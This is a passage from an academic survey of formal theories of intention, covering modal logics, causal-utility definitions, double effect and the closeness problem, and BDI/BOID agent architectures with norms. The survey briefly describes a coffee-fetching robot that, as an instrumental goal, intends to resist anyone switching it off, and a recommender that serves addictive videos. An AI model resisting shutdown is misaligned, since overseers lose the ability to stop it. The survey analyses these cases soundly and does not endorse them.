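However, the extra worlds also allow an agent to intend an end without intending the means it believes necessary. Suppose the patient is certain that she can't get a filling without going to the dentist. Strong realism still allows an intention world where she gets one at home. If the model includes that world, she intends to have the filling but doesn't intend to go. Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent needn't intend what it believes its intentions imply, and the proof applies to necessary means as well as to side effects. The logic therefore permits an agent that ignores Bratman's third role. A modeller can pick worlds that give the right answer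 about means, but only by knowing that answer beforehand.

Rao and Georgeff also leave persistence out of the definition of intention and add it through separate axioms, one for each type of agent. A *blindly committed* robot keeps trying to deliver the blood until it believes the blood has arrived, even if the ward has been destroyed. A *single-minded* robot also stops if it no longer believes the delivery is possible. An *open-minded* robot stops if the delivery is no longer among its goals, for example because the patient has gone home. Builders of BDI agents, which act on stored beliefs, desires and intentions, must choose among the same types of commitment.

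### Intentions as answers to "What to do?"

An agent expects both the means to an end and its side effects to accompany the end, so a logic that represents only what accompanies the end will treat them alike. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein try to distinguish them by considering what the agent is deciding. In their example, Carol intends to get drunk. If she believes she has to buy alcohol first, it would be irrational for her not to intend to buy it. She also expects a hangover, but it isn't irrational for her not to intend to have one.

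They represent the agent's *decision problem* as a set of mutually exclusive options. For the dental patient, these might be to go and have the filling, to go but refuse it, and to stay at home. A result is *defined* on the decision problem if it amounts to taking one of the options, or one of some group of them. "I go to the dentist" is defined, because it amounts to taking either of the first two. The agent intends A when:

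1. A is true in every world where the agent's intentions are carried out, and
2. A is defined on the agent's decision problem.

Like Cohen and Levesque, Beddor and Goldstein require the worlds in (1) to be ones the agent thinks possible, so the patient is in pain in all of them. But she might also be in pain at home with an untreated tooth, so "I am in pain" doesn't match any group of options, and she doesn't intend it.

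A further rule requires that an action be defined on the decision problem if the agent believes it is a necessary means to a result that is defined there. There is no such rule for effects. Beddor and Goldstein justify the difference on the grounds that thinking takes effort. Considering whether to go to the dentist makes the patient more likely to get her filling, while considering whether to be in pain doesn't.

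The theory also gives the right answer about some logical consequences of intentions. Police who intend to arrest whoever committed a murder don't intend there to have been a murder, even though their intention entails that there was one. Rao and Georgeff's agents would intend it, because they intend everything their intentions logically entail. In Beddor and Goldstein's theory, the proposition that there was a murder isn't defined on the decision problem, because nobody can rationally deliberate about something they are sure they can't control.

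But the patient may well think about the pain before she goes. If her options then include "have the filling and be in pain", the pain is defined and the logic counts it as intended. Beddor and Goldstein discuss a "reflective carouser" with the same problem. They suggest leaving out of the decision problem any act that the agent doesn't believe will help bring about what it wants. This gives the right result, but a program could apply the rule only if it already knew the agent's desires and what the agent thinks will promote them. Somebody therefore has to separate the means from the side effects before the logic can keep intentions coherent.

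Another problem arises when the patient is sure that the filling will hurt and that nothing else will. Beddor and Goldstein mention that the options could divide up just the worlds she thinks possible. If a modeller does this, she is in pain in exactly the worlds where she has the filling, so "I am in pain" is defined and she intends it. The modeller can avoid this by including some worlds that the patient has ruled out, such as one with a painless filling.

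### Keeping known equivalents apart

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that two statements can be equivalent, and the agent can know it, without the agent intending both. A *hyperintensional* operator is one that can treat equivalent statements differently. They give these examples:

- **Teeth.** A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50%. He intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance.
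- **Tax.** A monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble with the law. She knows that her taxes are paid exactly when her paid taxes go on ceremonies, but she doesn't intend to fund ceremonies.
- **Tickets.** A customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this is the train from platform 2 at 13:00 but is only thinking about the code. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for that train, but doesn't intend to sell one for platform 2.

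Everybody in these cases knows the equivalence, so ignorance can't explain them. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the first two in terms of control. The citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money.

The tax and ticket cases don't show that a theory must distinguish equivalent statements, though. The monarch could have built a road, and the railway could change its platforms. If the model includes worlds where those things happen, the statements are no longer equivalent, and Beddor and Goldstein's theory can distinguish them. The teeth case is the only one where this doesn't work, because a 50% chance of keeping one's teeth is a 50% chance of losing them in every world.

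It is also the easiest case to dispute. The patient intends to reduce his chance of losing his teeth from 100% to 50%, and he may also intend a 50% chance of losing them. "He intends to lose them with a 50% chance" may sound wrong only because it suggests that he is taking on a risk he could have avoided. Peet (2023) argues that people always intend one thing *rather than* another. On that view, one could say that the patient intends a 50% chance of losing his teeth rather than a certainty, but not rather than no chance.

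Khaitovich and Özgün's semantics is still worth having, because it is simple and doesn't depend on the modeller including the right extra worlds. They treat decision problems as basic objects instead of sets of options. A model specifies:

- for each world, the worlds where the agent's intentions are carried out;
- for each world, the decision problem the agent is facing there;
- for each atomic sentence (one with no "and", "or" or "not" in it), the problems that it would help to solve;
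- which problems are parts of larger ones. A sentence that helps to solve a problem also helps to solve any larger problem containing it.

The agent intends A, written I*A, when A is true in all the worlds where its intentions are carried out and A helps to solve the problem it is facing. In the tax case, the citizen's problem is how to avoid prosecution. "My taxes are paid" and "My taxes pay for ceremonies" are true in exactly the same worlds, but the citizen intends only the first because only the first helps to solve the problem.

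Writing ⊤ for a trivial truth, and saying that a statement is *relevant* if it helps to solve the agent's current problem, their axioms for intention are:

1. I⊤. The agent always intends the trivial truth.
2. If I*A*, then A is relevant.
3. If I*A*, then not I(¬*A*). Intentions are consistent.
4. I*A* and I*B* hold together exactly when I(*A* ∧ *B*) does.
5. If I*B*, B necessitates A, and A is relevant, then I*A*.

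Khaitovich and Özgün prove that these axioms, together with standard ones for necessity, are complete, which means that every formula true in all the models has a proof.

The fourth axiom is more contentious than it looks. Beddor and Goldstein also accept it, but they mention a skier who intends to visit each of fifteen resorts this winter and knows she always plans too much. It isn't clear that she intends to visit all fifteen. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals don't combine in the way the axiom requires. A robot can have a persistent goal of being in the pharmacy and another of being on the ward, without having the goal of being in both at once.

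Under these definitions, a compound sentence is relevant exactly when every atomic sentence in it is relevant. For an agent facing one problem, a program therefore only needs a list of the relevant atomic sentences. To test whether the agent intends what a sentence describes, the program checks that every atomic sentence in it is on the list and that the full sentence is true in all the worlds where the agent's intentions are carried out.

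What counts as intended depends almost entirely on the list, and the axioms hardly restrict what goes on it. They don't even require the list to include necessary means. If "I go to the dentist" isn't on the list, the patient can intend the filling without intending to go, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic. A builder should add Beddor and Goldstein's rule about means. Even then, somebody has to write the list, just as a programmer had to enter the intended consequences for the smart home.

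| Logic | An agent that intends A also intends | Where it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and Levesque | Anything logically equivalent to A, and side effects that it never stops expecting | The patient intends the pain unless she later changes her mind about it |
| Rao and Georgeff | Everything that A logically entails | The police intend there to have been a murder, and the patient need not intend to go to the dentist |
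| Beddor and Goldstein | Means it believes necessary, and other consequences defined on its decision problem | The citizen intends to fund ceremonies, if the model has no worlds where the monarch does otherwise |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | Necessary consequences that are relevant | The patient need not intend to go to the dentist, if the list leaves it out |

### "I intended only that he stop the trolley"

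All of these repairs exclude things from an agent's intentions, and they can exclude too much. In an online exchange about the trolley cases (Pogge and Maitzen 2012), Maitzen imagines that the person who pushed the heavy man might say, "I intended only that he stop the trolley". On this defence, the man's injuries were a foreseen side effect. Khaitovich and Özgün's semantics can represent the defence exactly, with a list of relevant sentences that includes "his body stops the trolley" but not "he dies". A reasoner that applied the doctrine of double effect to this model would find no intended harm, and would treat pushing the man like flipping the switch.

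The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists this *problem of closeness* among the standard criticisms of the principle. In another well-known case, a heavy man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, and the people trapped behind him blow him up with dynamite. They could say they intended only to clear the entrance. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the war is over.

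Fine-grained logics make the excuse easy to write down but aren't its source, since Bratman's roles for intention support it too. The pusher doesn't have to work out how to ensure the man's death, and the plan would succeed completely if the man stopped the trolley and walked away unhurt. For planning, it is right not to count the death as intended. A rescue robot that recorded the man's death as a commitment would have a reason to prevent paramedics from reaching him.

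One response is to accept the excuse and find another reason why pushing the man is wrong, such as his right not to be attacked. This keeps the definition of intention simple, but the doctrine of double effect can no longer explain the cases that made it attractive.

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, proposes a limit on how finely one can divide an intention. He distinguishes results that an intended event *causes* from those it *constitutes*. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes his death rather than causing it as a separate, later event, so anyone who intends the first also counts as intending the second. The patient's pain, by contrast, is an effect of the drilling. The pusher needs the trolley to crash into the man, and being crushed by a trolley is a serious injury even if death comes a minute later. He therefore intends grave harm,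 though perhaps not death, and that should be enough to make his act wrong under the doctrine.

In a causal model of the push case, the equation one_lives := ¬hit would be the same whether the collision caused the man's death or constituted it, so the builder would have to label each equation as causal or constitutive. But the logics can easily accommodate this label. Beddor and Goldstein allow extra requirements on decision problems in particular cases, for example that anyone deciding whether to buy a dog is also deciding whether to buy a mammal. A builder could likewise require that if an event is on the list of relevant sentences, any harm it constitutes is on the list too. The fifth axiom would then imply that the pusher intends the injury.

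In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) appeals to people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, and rejects any "metaphysics of 'closeness'". Most of us would say that pushing someone in front of a trolley is attacking him, and that paying tax isn't holding a ceremony. All four logics instead treat intending as a state of the agent's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most recent philosophers also explain intention this way, although followers of Elizabeth Anscombe resist it. Chappell's criterion seems right about the familiar cases, but it is less useful to a machine, whose options may include acts that nobody has an ordinary understanding of. People's descriptions of an act may also depend on whether they think it was wrong, in which case a reasoner that relied on those descriptions would be assuming the verdict it was supposed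 to reach.

Warren Quinn asked whether the harm comes from deliberately involving the victim in something so that the involvement serves the agent's purpose. This avoids the question of whether the agent intends the harm itself. The pusher involves the man in this way even if he only wants him to stop the trolley. The bystander in the switch case doesn't, because the person on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. FitzPatrick thinks Quinn's approach fails, and it does cover some acts that seem much less serious than the push. For example, if a robot asks a porter to carry blood along a wet corridor, foreseeing that he may slip, any injury would come from deliberately involving him in the robot's plan. The reasoner would also need to know whether the porter agreed to go and how great the danger was.

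Quinn's version is still the most practical of these proposals for a program. In the equations for the push and loop cases, the five live only if the trolley hits the one, so nobody has to decide whether his death is part of the intention or just very close to it. The planner can then keep its fine-grained record of its commitments, and the ethical reasoner can test separately whether the plan works by using someone.

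## Working out intention from causes and preferences

In all of these logics, somebody has to supply the agent's intentions, or a list of relevant sentences that largely settles them. A program can calculate the intentions instead if it has a model of causes and effects, the agent's beliefs, and how much the agent values each result. To test whether the agent intends a result, the program assumes that the result will happen anyway and checks whether the agent would still have a reason to act. The dental patient would stay at home if her tooth were going to mend by itself, so she is going to the dentist to have it mended. She would still go if she were going to be in pain either way, so she isn't going for the sake of the pain.

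Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turn this idea into definitions in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They use a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations for working out what would happen if someone set a variable to another value. The equations for switch, push and loop are small examples. The agent may be unsure which equations are right, so it gives each possibility a probability. It also gives each complete outcome a utility, so each act has an expected utility, calculated as in the anaesthetist's case.

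### Acts, variables and outcomes

By the first definition, an agent intends an *act* if it performs the act, had at least one other option, and had no option with a higher expected utility. An epileptic doesn't intend a seizure, because there was no other option. Chisholm's nervous nephew doesn't intend to run over the pedestrian, because he thinks the man is a stranger and would rather not hit him.

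This definition assumes that agents maximise expected utility. If a man smokes a cigarette although he would prefer, all things considered, not to, the definition implies that he doesn't intend to smoke it. The assumption is harmless for a planner that always picks its highest-scoring option, but it is wrong about a lot of human behaviour.

The second definition covers what the agent is trying to *affect*. It compares the act with a *reference set* of other acts. An agent intends to affect a variable by doing *a* if the variable belongs to some set *O* that meets two conditions:

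1. If the variables in *O* were going to take the values that *a* would give them, whatever the agent did, then some act in the reference set would be at least as good as *a*.
2. No smaller set contained in *O* passes the same test.

The second condition, *minimality*, keeps side effects out.

Finally, an agent intends a particular *outcome* if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the outcome is possible, and thinks no other possible value of the variable would be better. For example, a surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the operation may kill the patient. She intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the better value, so she intends survival, even if the patient dies during the operation.

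### Louis's bomb

Louis will get an inheritance if his cousin Rufus dies. He plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give Louis 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and −200 if he goes to jail. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both diners, and Louis has a 0.1 chance of going to jail if he plants it and no chance if he doesn't. Planting it then has an expected utility of 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 80.

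In a second version, Louis gets 50 for each death. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. The table shows what *not* planting it would be worth if one or both of the deaths were going to happen anyway:

| Deaths that happen anyway | 100 for Rufus | 50 for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, since 100 is more than 80. He therefore intends Rufus's death. Sibella's death doesn't pass the test by itself. The two deaths together do, but Rufus's alone is enough, so minimality excludes the pair and Louis doesn't intend Sibella's death.

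In the second version, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus were about to have a fatal heart attack, and would still plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were. Testing one death at a time would therefore show that he intended neither. If both deaths are fixed, so that they happen whatever he does, it is better for him not to plant the bomb. No smaller set of outcomes has this effect, so he intends both deaths.

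A court might not accept the first result, because lawyers also recognise indirect or *oblique* intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner always treat side effects as unintended. In an example of Ashton's that *The Reasons that Agents Act* repeats, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it, and so indirectly intends murder. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definitions. A reasoner for legal questions would need both direct and oblique intent. If it also applied double effect, it would have to keep them apart to avoid counting every almost certain harmful side effect as intended harm.

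### Choosing the alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the obvious reference set, every other act the agent could have performed, can fail. In their example, a philanthropist named Daniel values each supported school and clinic at 1. Program 1 supports five schools and four clinics, program 2 supports two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. Daniel picks program 1, which is worth 8. If the number of supported schools were fixed at five whatever he did, program 2 would be worth 9, so by the definition he intends to affect the schools. If the number of supported clinics were fixed at four instead, program 1 would still be best, since program 2 would be worth 5 and doing nothing 4, so by the definition he doesn't intend to help the clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to help both.

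Ties cause a worse problem. Suppose a hospital robot can take blood up to the ward in either of two identical lifts. If the reference set contains every other act, then using the second lift is as good as using the first even before the program fixes any variable. The empty set therefore passes the test, and minimality rules out every other set. By this test, the robot intends nothing by delivering the blood.

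Yet comparing an act only with doing nothing can miss a bad motive. In another of their examples, a man can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the time and trouble of either rescue. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. The program has to compare his act with saving Tom and Jim to find that he also intends to keep his shoes clean. If the shoes were going to stay clean anyway, saving Tom and Jim would be worth 19, more than saving George.

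Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives include whatever society regards as the moral choice. This is awkward for a reasoner that uses intentions to work out which choices are moral. It would be safer to run the test against one alternative at a time and report each answer with the alternative used. Daniel chose program 1 rather than doing nothing because he wanted to help both schools and clinics, and chose it rather than program 2 because he wanted to help schools. To deliver the blood, the robot used the first lift rather than staying put, but it had no reason to use that lift rather than the second. This fits Peet's view that people always intend one thing *rather than* another.

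### Switch, loop and the choice of variables

For the trolley cases, give the bystander one unit of utility for each survivor. Diverting the trolley is worth 5 in both switch and loop. The next table shows what doing nothing would be worth if a result of diverting were going to happen anyway:

| Result that happens anyway | Switch | Loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The five live | 6 | 6 |
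| The trolley hits the one | 0 | 5 |
| The one dies | 0 | 0 |

The bystander intends the results in the rows worth at least 5. In the switch case, she intends only that the five live. In the loop case, she also intends that the trolley hit the person on the side track, because the collision saves the five, but she doesn't intend that person's death.

The loop result depends on having separate variables for the collision and the death. If the model has a single variable for the death, and the five live exactly when it occurs, then fixing the death makes doing nothing worth 5, so she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if she can't imagine the trolley hitting someone without killing him. The choice of variables then depends partly on how she thinks, not only on the modeller. But it is odd for a bystander to have a better defence because she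 can imagine a miraculous survival. The closeness problem remains, but it now arises in choosing the variables rather than the relevant sentences.

The definition does detect some intended deaths without any merging. Suppose that, in switch, the person on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Diverting the trolley would then leave 15 people alive. Doing nothing would leave 6 alive if the five were going to live anyway, 10 if the one were going to die anyway, and 15 if both were true. Doing nothing matches diverting only in the last case, so the bystander intends both to save the five and to kill the one.

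Minimality can also exclude something the agent plainly wants. A student deciding whether to study for an exam values good grades at 10, the job they will get her at 10, and the effort of studying at −1, so studying is worth 19. If she would get good grades anyway, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. If she would get only the job anyway, not studying would be worth 10. By the definition, she intends to get good grades but not to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which takes over the value that the grades had. The student then intends to get the job as well. But a modeller would think of adding the variable only after noticing that the first answer was wrong.

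### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al.) objects mainly to the definition of an intended outcome. In its example, a program recommends videos to a user who prefers either comedy or drama, and who watches anything that matches that preference or is addictive. The program earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user also falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more, though the videos it shows don't affect whether this happens.

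The program shows an addictive video to keep the user awake and watching. It intends to affect what the user does, and the best possible value of that variable is "asleep with the app running". By the 2018 definition, the program therefore intends the user to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the user to stay awake and watch.

This result comes from the requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves have doubts about that requirement, since a doctor who hopes for a complete cure might also be happy with ten years' remission. A modeller could avoid the recommender result by using one variable for falling asleep and another for watching while awake, but the answer would then depend on the modeller having picked the right variables, as in the loop case.

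Ward and colleagues instead change what the test holds fixed. A *setting* is one complete way for chance events to turn out. In their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting when:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, and each of these has a set of settings attached. The sets attached to the outcome in question include the current setting.
2. If the agent's policy produced those outcomes in those settings, and they were going to happen there anyway, some alternative policy would have at least as high an expected utility.
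3. Leaving out any of the outcomes or settings would make condition 2 false.

In settings where the user falls asleep, they would do so under any policy. Guaranteeing this outcome changes nothing, so condition 3 removes those settings. The program intentionally causes the user to watch only in settings where its choice determines whether they watch.

The definition also works for the sniper who will probably miss. Suppose he values the target's death at 100, has a one-in-ten chance of hitting, and loses 1 by firing. Firing is then worth 9. If the target were going to die anyway in the settings where the shot would hit, not firing would be worth 10, so he would do better not to fire. He therefore intentionally causes the death in those settings, however unlikely they are. If he misses, the program can still work out what he was trying to do from the settings in which he would have succeeded.

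Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome *in the agent's own model*. Roughly, this means that some other decision would have prevented the outcome. So an agent can't intentionally cause something that it thinks will happen whatever it does. But they keep the minimality condition, so their definition gives the same wrong answer about the student and her job.

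The words "in the agent's own model" matter to anyone building a reasoner that also assigns blame. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, adapt the 2018 definition to settings with several agents, and suggest that it only makes sense to judge intent relative to the agent's own beliefs. For blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often prefer probabilities other than the agent's own. A doctor who didn't bother to read the warnings about a drug may honestly believe that it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. A program should use his own probabilities to work out what he intended, but it should judge how far he is to blame for the patient's death by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings.

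### Intermediate steps and instrumental goals

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. To do so, it must get the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. The robot could skip any step that was going to happen anyway, so it intends each of them. This includes staying switched on, although nobody gave it that goal.

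They also show how to rule out some intentions without numbers, by drawing an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. The same condition applies to an *instrumental control incentive*, an existing formal notion of an instrumental goal. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. No path runs from the car to Bob's utility, so he can't have intended to destroy it.

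A path from an outcome to the agent's utility shows only that the agent *might* intend the outcome. If Bob were sorry about the car, there would be such a path, but he still wouldn't have burned the garage to destroy the car. There is also a path in the switch case, because the bystander cares whether the one person lives, but she doesn't act in order to kill that person. The diagram is enough to show that Bob didn't intend to destroy the car in the original case, where he doesn't care about it. Showing that the bystander didn't intend the death also requires the equations and utilities.

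### Agents that don't maximise

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, drop the assumption that agents are rational. They also object to representing an agent by decision and utility variables, as Ward and colleagues do, because this makes the agent one more mechanism inside the system it is acting on. Instead, they link two copies of a causal model, one showing what would happen if the agent did not act and the other showing what happens when it does. The agent's action in the second copy depends on some result in the first.

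For example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. A smoker who would stop if smoking gave no pleasure, but would carry on if it left no tar, is smoking for the pleasure. The method doesn't require smoking to be the smoker's best option, so it also works for people who smoke against their better judgement.

However, dependence on a result doesn't show that the agent wants it. How much someone smokes can depend on the damage it does, because they would smoke more if it did none, but they are trying to avoid that damage. A program would also have to check the direction of the dependence. The basic version also allows only one goal variable, so it can't represent Louis wanting two deaths when neither death alone would be enough.

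In *Intents in Actions*, a paper for a conference on AI and law, Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure. For cases where it might not, they refer to Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) as taking the agent's knowledge into account.

### Whether utilities settle intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of winning a million dollars challenges all of these definitions. They are right that utilities alone don't determine intentions, and another version of the bomb case shows why. Suppose Louis gets 100 if Rufus dies, 5 if Sibella dies and -200 if he goes to jail. With a 0.1 chance of jail, planting the bomb is worth 85. Doing nothing would be better if Rufus survived, but not if only Sibella did, so Louis intends Rufus's death and not Sibella's. With a 0.01 chance of jail, planting the bomb is worth 103. Doing nothing would then be better only if both survived,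 so he intends both deaths. He assigns the same utilities to the outcomes in each case, but his intentions differ because in the second he would risk jail just to kill Sibella.

The definitions use beliefs and available acts as well as utilities, which deals with most of the million-dollar example. Someone who never buys a ticket performs no act by which they could intend to win. Someone who buys one for fun may not intend to win either. Suppose the ticket costs 2, its expected winnings are worth 1 and the buyer gets 3 from daydreaming about them, so buying is worth 2 overall. If the buyer could have the daydreams alone without a ticket, not buying would be worth 3. Since that is more than buying is worth, the buyer intends only to enjoy the daydreams.

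By the definition, a serious gambler who thinks the ticket is a good investment does intend to win. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree that this sounds strange and that "hopes" would be a better word. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that intentions depend on the perceived probability of success as well as on utility, so the two sides disagree less than the example suggests.

Their two self-driving cars are a harder test, because the cars have the same utility function and only the second intends to kill dogs. If the cars also had the same beliefs and options, the 2018 definitions would give them the same intentions. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use "utility" for the *goodness* of effects, as a consequentialist would, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use it for what the agent *prefers*. Two cars can therefore have the same utility function in the first sense and still have different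 preferences.

Suppose hitting the human is worth −100 to each car, and hitting the dog is worth −10 to the first car and +5 to the second. When the first car swerves into the dog, it intends only to spare the human. For the second car, swerving is worth 5. If the human would be safe anyway, not swerving would be worth 0, so the car would still swerve. Not swerving becomes as good only if the dog would also die anyway, so the car intends both to spare the human and to kill the dog. The program gets the answer that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want without a separate entry for intention, but it needs a table of the car's preferences as well as a table of what is good.

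This kind of calculation has two limits. First, an agent that doesn't maximise utility may have a reason for an act without acting for that reason. A doctor who likes both helping patients and earning fees might treat someone only to help, but the calculation would count the fee as part of her purpose if she values it enough. Second, the calculation needs an act to test, so it can't detect the hospital robot's intention at noon to deliver blood at three o'clock if the robot hasn't started acting on it. Ward and colleagues distinguish such intentions for the future from the intention with which an agent acts.

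### Which notions to leave undefined

Ward and colleagues criticize belief-desire-intention frameworks because they "usually take intention to be a primitive notion". This is true of Rao and Georgeff's logic and of the calculus that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use, where intention is a basic operator, but not of Cohen and Levesque's logic, which defines intention as a kind of persistent goal, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a better objection, that Cohen and Levesque's logic can't express utilities or what would have happened otherwise.

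Every theory has to leave some concepts undefined. Cohen and Levesque start from beliefs and goals, and the causal definitions from probabilities and utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents don't "have" complete sets of probabilities or utilities, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation. The test for intended outcomes also requires searching through sets of outcome variables. Twenty variables form over a million sets, though only 1,350 of these have one to three members. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect that few outcomes matter to an agent in practice, which would keep the search manageable.

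If an agent's controller stores its intentions and acts on them, reading the store is simpler than calculating the intentions, and the store includes plans for later. An engineer who also has the controller's utilities can use the calculation to check the stored intentions. Suppose the smart home's controller assigns utility only to the saving on heating. If the heating were going to go off anyway, the controller would not evacuate anyone. People leaving, the purpose entered in the model, would still pass the test because it is a means to that saving. The engineer therefore has to look at everything that passes, which would include the heating going off but not the people's safety.

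## Putting norms into agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

A BDI agent's program works on three collections of data: beliefs about the world, desires (results it would like to bring about) and intentions (desires it has committed to). An engineer can read the intentions directly from this data. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, trace this design to Bratman's theory of planning. They also describe two languages for writing such agents: JACK, an extension of Java, and Jason, one of the most widely used. An ethical reasoner inside the agent could look up what the agent intends, but whether it does depends on where in the program the designer adds norms.

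### The control loop

A BDI agent repeats five steps. For the hospital robot, they might go like this:

1. **Perceive.** A message arrives that a ward needs blood by three o'clock.
2. **Revise beliefs.** The robot adds the request to its beliefs.
3. **Generate options.** It lists the goals it could pursue now, such as delivering the blood or recharging.
4. **Choose intentions.** It commits to the delivery and picks a plan for it.
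5. **Act.** It carries out the next step of the plan and returns to step 1.

In most of these languages, a programmer writes the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a set of conditions under which it applies, and a list of steps.

Suppose the hospital forbids robots to enter the isolation ward. This norm can enter the loop in four places:

| The norm enters as | What the robot does with it | What can go wrong |
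| --- | --- | --- |
| A belief | Stores "entering is forbidden" | Nothing happens unless some plan refers to the belief |
| A source of goals | Adds the goal of staying out | The goal competes with others and may lose |
| A filter on plans | Discards every route through the ward | No route may be left |
| A judge of intentions | Examines the chosen plan together with the goal it serves | The robot has to choose again if it fails |

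Only a check on intentions takes into account why a robot is entering the ward. It could let in a robot that is going to put out a fire and stop one that is taking a short cut. A filter on plans would stop both, unless somebody had written an exception for fires in advance.

### BOID and its agent types

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to the agent, giving it four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component holds rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". Rules can conflict within a component, as when it is obligatory to be honest and obligatory to be polite, or between any two, three or four components, making fifteen kinds of conflict.

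The agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override. It then looks for rules whose condition is already among its conclusions and whose own conclusion doesn't contradict them. It applies the highest-ranked of these rules, adds the result and looks again, until no rule has anything to add. (The formal definition doesn't exclude rules whose conclusions the agent has already added. A programmer has to exclude them, or the agent will apply the same rule forever.)

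An agent's *type* is the order in which its components overrule each other, strongest first. In a BIOD agent, for example, every belief rule outranks every intention rule, and desires come last. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider the six that begin with beliefs, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They call an agent *social* if obligations outrank desires and *selfish* if desires outrank obligations. An agent is *simple-minded*, or stable, if its earlier intentions outrank both.

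One of their example conflicts has three rules:

- **Intention:** go to a conference.
- **Desire:** stay in a luxury hotel.
- **Obligation:** if you go to the conference, don't stay in a luxury hotel.

Running these rules through three of the orders gives:

| Order | Conclusions, in the order the agent adds them | Obligation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIOD (social, stable) | Go to the conference; no luxury hotel | Kept |
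| BIDO (selfish, stable) | Go to the conference; luxury hotel | Broken |
| BODI (social) | Luxury hotel; go to the conference | Broken |

The BODI result is surprising because this agent ranks obligations above both desires and intentions. The obligation applies only to someone who is going to the conference, and the agent settles on the hotel before it concludes that it is going. By then the obligation contradicts an existing conclusion, so the agent can't apply it. Ranking obligations high is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent keeps conditional obligations.

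Broersen and colleagues discuss a related case from earlier work by Dignum and others. Al owes a piece of work to Bob and another to Chris, and can't do both. If he doesn't intend to do Bob's, he has to tell Bob. This duty doesn't exist until Al decides, but if Bob would take the news badly, avoiding it may be the best reason for doing Bob's work. A program that compared only the two conflicting duties would not take this into account. The full BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and passes them to another component, which selects one. If the hotel rule and the desire for luxury had no fixed ranking, one set would contain the expensive hotel and another would not, and the selector could compare them.

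A fixed order of components is also crude. In a social agent, every obligation outranks every desire, whether or not the obligation is moral, so a dress code would override a desire to help an injured stranger unless somebody had also entered helping as an obligation. Almost two decades later, Broersen (2020) took up the separate question of what would make such an agent ethical, in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*.

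The final set of conclusions doesn't show why the agent adopted each of them. Broersen and colleagues mention that a program may in practice keep a list of the rules it applied, which would be a simple record of motives. But this record can mislead. Suppose a company's agent has both an obligation to cut pollution and a desire to do so for the publicity. If the agent is social, it applies the obligation first and draws the conclusion from that, so the list will always show it acting out of duty, even if the desire alone would have been enough.

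*BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extends the architecture with anticipation and reasoning from purposes, to make explicit why an agent adopts a future goal and forms an intention.

### Norms with weights, and norms that arrive later

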